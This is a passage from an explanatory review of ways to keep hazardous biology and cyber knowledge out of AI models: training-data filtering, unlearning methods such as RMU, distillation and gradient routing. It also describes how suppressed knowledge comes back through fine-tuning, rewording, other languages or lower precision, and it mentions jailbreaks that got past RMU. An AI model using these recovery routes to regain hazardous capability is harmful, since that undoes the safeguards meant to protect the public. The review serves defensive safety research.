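Developers may also become less willing to discard text. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that remove low-quality web pages and found signs that, when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce, training on everything can eventually work better than training on the filtered selection. Those filters weren't designed to remove hazardous material, so the result doesn't show that a biology filter stops working. But it suggests that, as fresh text runs short, developers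 will find it harder to justify discarding 8% of the documents to remove a much smaller amount of hazardous material.

### A genome model without the viruses of animals and plants

The developers of Evo 2, a larger model, also filtered its training data. Evo 2 trains on DNA instead of sentences and learns to predict the next nucleotide, or letter, of a genome. The larger of its two versions has 40 billion weights. According to NVIDIA, the training data covered all domains of life and contained 9 trillion nucleotides, but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers kept viruses that infect bacteria. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the exclusion was meant to reduce misuse.

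The developers found that Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses much less well than those of other organisms. In their tests, its estimates of how mutations affect proteins were good for proteins from bacteria and humans, but close to chance for proteins from viruses that infect humans. So the model had learned about one large group of viruses and about the hosts of the excluded viruses, but little about the excluded viruses themselves.

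The gap here is clearer than in the language models, but the tasks may be less closely related than they sound. Viruses of bacteria and viruses of animals often have very little DNA sequence in common, so a model trained on one group learns little that applies to the other. There is also no public version of Evo 2 trained with the excluded viruses, so it's hard to know how much of the weakness comes from the filter. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* both found that the exclusion isn't enough to secure an openly published model, because further training can restore some of the missing ability.

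### What filtering costs

A developer who filters training data has to choose which subject to exclude before training begins. Each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 15,600 processor-hours, so it was practical to try several filters. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million, roughly 130 times as many. If its developer later decided that another subject was too dangerous to include, it would have to repeat most of the training or try to remove the subject from the finished model.

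The developer also needs a good collection of examples to define the domain. O'Brien and colleagues had the WMDP benchmark's papers and adopted its boundary instead of drawing their own. For a subject without such a collection, experts would have to assemble one. The documents the filter removes form a second collection, which is itself sensitive. The researchers published their models but withheld these documents.

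People who protect others from disease need much of the same knowledge. Vaccine designers and officials tracking an outbreak need to know how viruses spread and change, and some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. EleutherAI suggests using the main weakness of filtering to help these people. A company could keep the withheld knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. This would work only while the company controlled the model. A hospital or university that had downloaded the weights would have to supply the documents itself or train the model further.

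Filtering also removes some text about ordinary biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a small random sample of what the milder filter had removed. The sample included a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a summary of research on lung transplants and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. Some of the removed documents were not about biology, such as a news report on oil prices that mentioned a Covid variant and an article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic. The researchers acknowledge that the filters probably remove a lot of harmless text, and expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

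To check whether the models still knew harmless biology, they scored MMLU's high-school and college biology questions separately. They describe the effect of filtering on general capabilities, including performance on these questions, as minor. But there are only about 450 such questions, so a loss of 3 or 4 points would be hard to tell from chance, and they cover fairly basic material.

O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both their MMLU tests because these subjects overlap so much with WMDP-Bio. This sensibly avoids counting the forget domain as a loss, but the results therefore show little about the subjects closest to that domain. Immunology had no separate test either. The word list contains ordinary immunology terms, such as "memory B cells", and the strict filter dropped any document that used two listed terms. A model trained that way probably knows less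 immunology than it otherwise would, even though its knowledge of basic biology seems largely intact.

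## Unlearning hazardous knowledge after training

Unlike filtering, unlearning starts from a finished model and needs only a modest collection of examples from the domain to be forgotten. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of hazardous knowledge, called WMDP, and a method for removing that knowledge, called RMU. O'Brien and colleagues later used WMDP's biology questions to measure filtering, and Rathi and Radford found RMU much easier to undo than filtering.

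### What the questions measure

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. In its conference version, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would spread dangerous information, so the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to that information, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that a specialist considered too sensitive.

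Li and colleagues kept the 122 dropped biology questions private and used them to test Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. So the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more sensitive ones, at least for recalled facts.

### How RMU works

RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, acts on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. It fine-tunes the model to minimise

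$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the model's activations on texts from the forget domain and one arbitrary point, $c\mathbf{u}$. Each text $x_f$ is $L_f$ tokens long, and $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the activation that the model being trained produces for token $t$ at one chosen layer. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed unit vector with a randomly chosen direction, and the constant $c$ lengthens it.

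The second term covers texts $x_r$ that the model should still handle normally. $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ is the activation from a frozen copy of the original model, so this term grows when the new model's activations on harmless text differ more from the original's. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term relative to the forgetting term.

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and that the target $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is (6, 8). Two words from a virology paper have activations (1, 2) and (3, 0), whose squared distances from the target are 61 and 73. Training moves both activations towards the target. If both reached it, the later layers would receive the same input for both words and could no longer distinguish them.

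The forget texts for biology were the research papers that the question writers had used, and those for computer security were passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. RMU doesn't involve training on the questions, so a lower score can't come from the model learning to avoid particular answers. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's other abilities.

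RMU changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen layer and the two before it. This saves memory but leaves any facts stored in the other layers in place.

### Scores before and after

The table shows three open models' scores before and after RMU. MMLU tests academic and professional subjects. Guessing scores 25 on all three tests. The percentages in brackets, calculated from the scores, are the share of the above-chance score that remained after RMU.

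| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 (16%) | 44.0 → 28.2 (17%) | 58.1 → 57.1 (97%) |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 (11%) | 49.7 → 29.0 (16%) | 72.6 → 70.6 (96%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 (18%) | 52.0 → 30.8 (21%) | 68.2 → 67.1 (97%) |

RMU did far better than earlier methods. SCRUB, the most effective of three older methods on biology, reduced Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 43.8, and the model's score on a test of conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.43. With RMU, the conversation score was 7.10.

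The unlearning was less precise than the MMLU average suggests. Li and colleagues found that, among the subjects closest to the forget domain, the model kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They concluded that the method unlearns too much. MMLU has nearly sixty subjects, so scores on two of them could fall from 60 to 25 and lower an unweighted average by only 1.2 points.

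Some of this damage may come from the choice of harmless text. The second term protects only what the retain texts cover, and Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better without them, because text so close to the forget domain tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. This is expected if the two subjects are entangled, because protecting virology would also protect some of the hazardous knowledge.

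### Testing whether the knowledge left

Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. Another experiment tested an earlier version of the method on only two questions. An automated search for prompts that would extract hazardous answers had not succeeded after 2,500 steps on the treated model, but took fewer than 50 on the untreated one.

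Probes are a weak check on RMU in particular. They read activations, which RMU scrambles, so they can miss facts that the weights still contain. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that people have got past RMU with hand-written jailbreaks, even though probes find almost nothing.

Deeb and Roger used a relearning test instead. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the models on some of the facts it had targeted and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first set. For example, learning the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another. A better score therefore had to come from recovered knowledge rather than new learning.

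The method works because unlearning usually hides a whole subject at once, so fine-tuning on some of the subject's facts brings back the rest. O'Brien and colleagues later used similar reasoning when they fine-tuned treated models on ordinary encyclopedia text.

Deeb and Roger also put the goal in mathematical terms. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $\theta$ be the weights after training. An unlearning process $U$ has removed the fact if

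$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the treated weights would have looked the same if the organisation had been founded a year later. Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so the score on the held-out facts serves as an estimate.

The researchers mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and tested RMU and two other methods. Gradient difference makes the model's predictions worse on the forget texts while training it normally on others, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. They kept each method weak enough that accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5%. They then divided each set of facts into five groups of 157, fine-tuned the treated model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth.

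They measured the result by

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{treated model's accuracy on held-out facts after fine-tuning}}{\text{original model's accuracy on them after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. These facts were dates of twentieth-century events and answers to questions from MMLU and WMDP, with overlapping WMDP questions removed.

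The formula doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scored 60 and the treated one 53, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the treated model would have regained 80% of the original's score above chance. A model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 42%. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

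Stronger unlearning didn't help either. In the test with dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other subjects had fallen to 25%, and fine-tuning still restored much of the forgotten material. So the need to preserve the rest of the model doesn't fully explain why the methods failed.

Two of the three methods did remove most of one set of facts. The researchers invented people with random years of birth, taught these facts to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied each method. RMU again left most of the information behind, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same recovery fine-tuning, so those two methods can have left little of the information. Facts added by fine-tuning may be stored more superficially than facts from pretraining. Some popular unlearning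 tests use invented facts for convenience, so they probably make the methods look better than they are.

A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that a fact was gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some wouldn't recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create something like this by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly restored it to 83%, but a more thorough method might have kept the birthdays hidden from the test.

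The test also applies only to separate facts. Nobody can divide programming into two unrelated halves, so training on one half would also teach the other, and the results couldn't show whether the model had recovered a hidden skill or learned a new one. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from WMDP for this reason. The test therefore doesn't show whether unlearning hides skills as shallowly as it hides facts.

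### The same answers from two different networks

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if unlearning looked perfect judging by a model's outputs. They trained a small network of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second network, called the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two networks' outputs matched almost exactly.

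Judged by its answers, the bilingual network had now forgotten Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it and the oracle on Korean, the bilingual network learned the language much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the networks had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

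The two copies gave nearly the same answers, but one started from random weights and had no Korean to erase. The other started as a bilingual network, and training it to copy another network's outputs created no pressure to remove the Korean it wasn't using.

A developer who had an oracle wouldn't need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with a model treated by an ordinary unlearning method, and trained a fresh network to copy that model. Michaud and colleagues used the same technique, distillation, to make small specialists. The fresh network resisted relearning much better than the model it had copied, and in some cases nearly as well as a network trained on perfectly filtered data.

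How well distillation works depends on which model the fresh network copies. In arithmetic, the model produced by the best unlearning method solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems but only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. The RMU model solved 62% and 6.8%. The network distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the best method's model, though more resistant than the RMU model itself. The best method's results also show that unlearning can separate two fairly close skills, at least in a small network that learned both from artificial problems.

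### What the extra training costs

Distilling into a fresh network means training a whole model again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the treated model instead of discarding it. They replaced its weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind that sets a new network's starting weights, $\beta$ is the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (all the old weights gone). They then repaired the network by training it to copy the treated model's outputs. The retained abilities come back because those outputs express them, while the hidden ones have no such help.

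More damage made the forgetting more durable, but the repair then took more compute. For Korean, durability grew roughly in step with the compute used, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, the benefit was substantial only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, the method matched a network trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute.

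That is a modest saving, but many companies already distil large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. Unlearning before distillation would add little to their costs.

Lee and colleagues also argue that their method requires less labelling, since it needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while a filter has to judge every document. But O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for hazardous biology that added less than 1% to training compute, so labelling may not be much of an obstacle. The remaining advantage is that a developer can choose the forget domain after pretraining.

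The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, shrank its weights by a quarter without adding noise, and then repaired it. This slowed relearning of both biology and computer security under seven kinds of fine-tuning. However, MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some methods that needed less computation balanced durable forgetting and general ability about as well. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. A company could afford to use much more, but nobody has reported doing this on a large commercial model.

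### Unlearning in 2025 and 2026

RMU is now more a baseline than a leading method. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces a method that lowers WMDP scores further than RMU does on two small models, including Zephyr-7B, while keeping MMLU scores slightly higher. RMU already looked successful on both measures in 2024, so these results alone show only that a newer method suppresses hazardous answers better and does slightly less damage to general performance.

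*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers published since 2021 and sorts the methods by when they act. Most change a trained model's weights, as RMU does. Some leave the weights unchanged and act when someone uses the model, such as by altering the prompt or blocking certain outputs.

*K-Bench* (2026), which tests thirteen methods on models that act as agents, describes a weakness in each approach. Methods that change the weights usually assume that a set of questions and answers can reveal any remaining knowledge. Methods applied while the model is in use preserve general ability but may only block the output and leave the knowledge intact.

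Hidden knowledge can also come back without fine-tuning. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) lists studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten material by rewording questions, asking in another language, or storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision. Lowering precision is a routine way to save memory, so a user might undo the unlearning by accident.

The best evidence of durable forgetting after training therefore comes from methods that rebuild much of the network, such as the one Lee and colleagues use. Even that evidence is strongest for small networks and artificial tasks.

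### What counts as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues argue that most of this work shouldn't be called unlearning at all. The term originally meant deleting the influence of particular training data, for example because a person had withdrawn consent or a publisher had won a copyright case. Let $D$ be all the training data, $F$ the part to forget, and $R$ the rest. Training involves chance, since the starting weights are random, so training on $R$ produces one of many possible models. Call the result $\Theta_R$, and call the model after unlearning $\Theta'$. Unlearning is exact if

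$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ here means the probability distribution over possible models rather than a loss. The treated model must be a typical product of training without $F$, but it needn't match any one retrained model weight for weight.

This is rarely achievable for a large model, so researchers mostly use an approximate version:

$$\text{Dist}\left(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\right) \le \tau.$$

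Here $\text{Dist}$ is some measure of the difference between the distributions and $\tau$ is how much difference one will tolerate. A popular choice, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy, requires for every set $S$ of possible results that

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no result could be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

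Yoon and colleagues allow the measure to compare either weights or behaviour, and this choice can determine whether a model passes. The bilingual network that Lee and colleagues trained to copy the oracle would pass a comparison of outputs even with a very small $\tau$, although it still had Korean in its weights. A comparison of behaviour therefore has to include how the models respond to further training, and Yoon and colleagues recommend recovery tests that compare the treated model with a retrained one.

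Developers usually don't retrain a large model without the unwanted data. Qiu and colleagues consider full retraining generally infeasible and set a looser goal, which is for the model to forget the unwanted content and keep everything else. Some developers can prepare for deletion by dividing their data into portions and saving a copy of the model as they add each one. They can then restart from a copy saved before they added the unwanted portion, but this doesn't help if the model has already been trained without saving such copies.

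The looser goal conflicts with the original definition when the unwanted data taught the model something useful. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical solutions copied from another company's model without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. After unlearning, the model may be unable to reproduce any of the solutions but still be better at mathematics because of them. If a model trained without the solutions would lack that improvement, unlearning under the original definition has to remove it.

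Unlearning could greatly reduce a model's other abilities. Ren and colleagues' model got much of its skill at competition mathematics from solutions of the number game Countdown, so truly unlearning those solutions would remove that skill too. A method that made the model unable to play Countdown without harming its mathematics might be very useful, but it would not have removed the influence of the data.

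### A useful model or a faithful one

A developer worried about misuse might object that the aim is a model that can't help with an attack and is otherwise as good as possible, whether or not any training run could have produced it. In response to a version of this objection, Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may not be what people want, since it may invent answers where it lacks information. But they argue that a developer with other aims should call the work something else, such as suppression or editing, and judge it by those aims. They put WMDP in this category because it measures whether a capability has fallen, not whether the influence of particular documents has been removed.

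The developer's case is more than a dispute about words, because a model could be faithfully unlearned and still be unsafe. If the hazardous facts in $F$ also appear elsewhere in the training data, a model retrained without $F$ would still know them, and a perfectly unlearned model should too. For example, deleting the research papers that Li and colleagues used as forget texts would leave in place any other papers and web pages that contain the same facts.

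But a developer who rejects the retrained model as a goal still needs a similar model for comparison in a relearning test. Because they had trained an oracle, Lee and colleagues could tell that Korean was hidden rather than removed. A company with one enormous model and no filtered copy would have to use smaller models for the comparison.

How to judge RMU's damage to virology also depends on the standard. A model that had never read the hazardous papers would probably know less virology than the original, so faithful unlearning requires some loss. Nobody trained that model, so it's unclear whether RMU removed too much or too little by this standard. For a developer who wants a model that can teach introductory virology, any loss is a defect. But a model that keeps more virology may have less to learn to regain the hazardous part.

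Li and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this conflict by keeping two models. The public would use the treated model, while virologists and security professionals could use the original after the company verified their identity. The treated model would then only need to withstand what customers can do without access to its weights. If the company let customers fine-tune it, the company could apply unlearning again before deploying each fine-tuned version.

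## Confining a subject to removable parts of a network

Some researchers choose before training where a network will store a subject, whereas unlearning starts with a network that has already stored it in places no one chose. They steer what the model learns about the subject into a small set of weights, which they delete when training ends. If this works, a developer doesn't need to find every document on the subject, and a single training run can produce one model with that knowledge and one without it.

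### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple way to steer what each part of a network learns. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, where a 1 lets a part of the network learn from the example and a 0 stops it. The mask controls only which weights change, and the network still uses all of them to make each prediction.

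Cloud and colleagues confined a model's learning about the word "California" to one of the many numbers that its layers pass to each other. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", so the number represented a wider subject than the single word the researchers had targeted.

The researchers then tried to make a small model trained on children's stories forget those that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland. They used gradient routing to direct learning from these stories into extra neurons, which they deleted after training. When they labelled all such stories, filtering them out of the training data worked better than gradient routing, and gradient routing was no harder to undo than RMU once they had corrected for its general damage to the model. When they left some of the stories unlabelled, gradient routing worked better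 than filtering. But it made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

A trial on a model with 700 million weights used only 20 labels, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. After a little repair training on web pages, then a relearning test with two biology texts, the increases fell to 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web pages. The remaining damage was mostly in biology, though two texts make a very mild relearning test.

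### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Before training, the developer sets aside a small share of the neurons in each layer and one attention head, a component that carries information between words. Here $\theta_f$ denotes the weights in these parts and $\theta_r$ denotes all the others. In the biology experiment described below, $\theta_f$ covered 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 heads in each layer.

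A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups. The first is text it confidently assigns to the forget domain, the second is text it confidently assigns elsewhere, and the third, which can be by far the largest, is everything else. The third group counts as unlabelled and includes any forget text that the classifier missed. Leaving out the refinements of the optimiser, each training step of size $\eta$ follows one of three rules:

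$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{forget text:} \quad & \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f} L(\theta_f, \theta_r), && \theta_r \text{ stays fixed} \\
\text{unlabelled text:} \quad & (\theta_f, \theta_r) \leftarrow (\theta_f, \theta_r) - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_f, \theta_r) \\
\text{retain text:} \quad & \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_r} L(0, \theta_r), && \theta_f \text{ stays fixed}
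\end{aligned}
$$

Under the first rule, the model uses all its weights to predict a biology article, but training on the article updates only $\theta_f$. The second rule is ordinary training. Under the third, the program sets $\theta_f$ to zero during prediction, which trains the model to work without those weights. At the end of training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero permanently.

The original method blocked the error signal partway through the network. This also altered the gradients of weights further back, and forget text could still update some shared weights. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for $\theta_r$.

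### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could mix a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled text and measure how much Spanish the model learned from them.

They measured this by training ordinary models on all the English plus various amounts of Spanish. For each SGTM model, they found how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, and defined

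$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{Spanish tokens hidden in the unlabelled text}}.$$

With a fifth of the Spanish hidden, about 144 million tokens, the SGTM model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same stories would have a leakage of 100% by definition, since a model learns normally from whatever its filter lets through. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as the hidden share rose to 40%. It was lower in larger models, although the largest had 64 million weights.

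These percentages may be too favourable. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss without showing that the model has lost any knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results but not in the leakage measurements. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from other subjects because so much of its vocabulary is distinct.

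The method also made the model worse at English. In a run with 1% of the Spanish hidden, the SGTM model finished about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was after 80% of its training. It had forgotten Spanish almost as thoroughly as a model trained with a perfect filter. In a wider set of tests, SGTM's advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish, and disappeared when it caught all of it.

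### Absorption

Unlabelled forget text tends to train the weights already set aside for it, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that routing a limited set of examples creates features in those weights that are useful for the whole subject. These features would then help the model predict related text that nobody labelled, so the remaining error would be small and the other weights would have little left to learn.

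An invented example shows the last step. Suppose that a model's knowledge of a Spanish word is $f + r$, where $f$ is stored in the removable weights and $r$ in the others. Both start at zero, and training stops when the sum reaches 1. Each labelled example increases $f$ alone, while each unlabelled one increases $f$ and $r$ equally. If a share $u$ of the examples is unlabelled and the two kinds are evenly mixed, $r$ grows $u$ times as fast as $f$, so it finishes at

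$$r = \frac{u}{1+u}.$$

If a fifth of the examples are unlabelled, deleting the removable weights leaves only a sixth of the knowledge. If a filter missed the same fifth, a model trained on the filtered data would have no removable weights in which to store what it learned from them, and $r$ would reach 1 with enough examples.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a trained SGTM model by switching off all the masks and measuring which weights each story would change. Spanish stories mainly changed the weights set aside for Spanish, and English stories mainly changed the remaining weights. But the remaining weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

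Absorption would be most useful for hazardous subjects, where no filter catches everything. But the Spanish experiment hid stories at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those with unusual vocabulary. These documents may share less with the labelled text and so be less likely to train the same weights. The experiments with "California" and with 20 virology words suggest that absorption can reach somewhat beyond the labels, but nobody has measured how far.

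### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they included the classifier's own mistakes. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

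The table gives the compute slowdown for each method, calculated from percentages that the researchers report.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 20 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Strict filter | 25 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| SGTM | 100 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

The figure of 100 could be anything from about 67 to 200, because the reported percentage is rounded. The models trained on filtered data do slightly better than the ordinary model on general subjects because the researchers replaced the dropped articles with more training on the rest.

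Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter, because at any given loss on the other subjects, its loss on biology is higher. But this comparison uses models from different points in training, and a developer would normally deploy the finished one. The finished weak-filter model lost far less knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the SGTM model did, and it was already as poor at biology as an ordinary model trained with a twentieth of the compute. SGTM is clearly preferable only if removing the remaining biology knowledge matters more than the extra damage to neighbouring subjects.

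Absorption may cause some of that damage. An article on a disease contains a lot of biology, so when the model trains on it without a label, part of what it learns probably goes into the weights set aside for biology. Deleting those weights then removes some medicine too. Absorption would affect correctly labelled medicine as well as mislabelled biology, because the method can't tell which of the two an unlabelled article is.

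The researchers repeated the experiment with military history as the forget domain and found a similar pattern. They also checked that the higher loss in the biology test came from many words rather than a few extreme ones.

### The relearning test

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the biology knowledge was gone by fine-tuning each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched the ordinary model's.

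| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the ordinary model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the SGTM model needed two thirds as much to catch up. By that measure, most of the biology was missing from the model rather than hidden in it, whereas RMU had evidently only suppressed it.

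Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up on medicine with hundreds of times fewer tokens, probably in part because they could lower their loss by learning the style of research papers. The Wikipedia models had already learned the style of the test articles.

The SGTM model was slightly weaker overall than the others, which might also have slowed its relearning. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about the same as the SGTM model's. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn the biology as the model trained with the weak filter. Its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had hidden some of the biology only superficially.

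### One training run, several models

An SGTM model still has its biology weights until the final deletion. A company could give vetted laboratories the version with those weights and everyone else the version without them. Li and colleagues suggested a similar division for unlearning, but the removed knowledge would be harder to restore to the public version with SGTM than with unlearning.

It is hard to train a model that is good at a subject before the deletion and bad at it afterwards. In the main Wikipedia experiment, the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a slowdown of nearly 7, because a few neurons had to learn almost the whole subject. Shilov and colleagues then set aside more neurons and let biology text train some of the shared weights. This reduced the slowdown before deletion to 1.4, but it also reduced the slowdown after deletion from 100 to about 8.

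In work by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, Roland and colleagues developed this idea further with a method called GRAM. They add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer, alongside a large core that is always active. On virology text, the model uses the core and the virology module. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a probability the developer chooses.

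This probability sets how much the subjects share. In a test on children's stories about chosen topics, Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one by the point in training at which the ordinary model had reached the same loss. When the core never learned from the restricted stories, deleting a topic's module left the model as good at that topic as the ordinary model had been 69% of the way through training. When the core always learned from them, the figure was 89%, and a little fine-tuning raised it to 97%. But the shared learning also made the model better at the topics it was supposed to keep. (The figures are high partly because a model can predict much of a story about aliens from what it knows about stories in general.)

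In a more realistic trial, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers. It had separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. By deleting modules, they could make it perform much like any of five models trained on differently filtered data. Training it took a fifth of the compute needed to train all five. The modules also worked together, although the model had never trained with all four switched on. The four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need a separate model trained on filtered data.

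Another method, which needs no gradient routing, did about as well as GRAM in this trial. It trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a separate small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each restricted subject. This is close to Rathi and Radford's suggestion of adding a missing subject later. GRAM did better when a user needed several subjects at once, because the adapters interfered with each other.

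GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. After the researchers removed half of the labels at random, the models trained with filtering or adapters were as good at the subjects they were meant to forget as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The GRAM model was only as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. In both cases, general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's.

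The separation lasts only while the restricted modules are inaccessible. Roland and colleagues could fully restore a subject by turning its module back on, so a developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the restricted modules first.

### Larger models

The Wikipedia model was tiny by commercial standards, so Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models with up to 5 billion weights. On the removed subjects, the gap between these models and ordinary ones widened with size, much as it does with filtering. However, they did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion weights the score for retained virology was out of line with the rest. In their shorter account, they add that the bigger GRAM models were still better in absolute terms than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

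*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing on models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, which its authors believe are the largest models the method has been used on so far. Those experiments route learning into adapters on a frozen model, so deleting an adapter can remove what the model learned there but not what it learned in pretraining.

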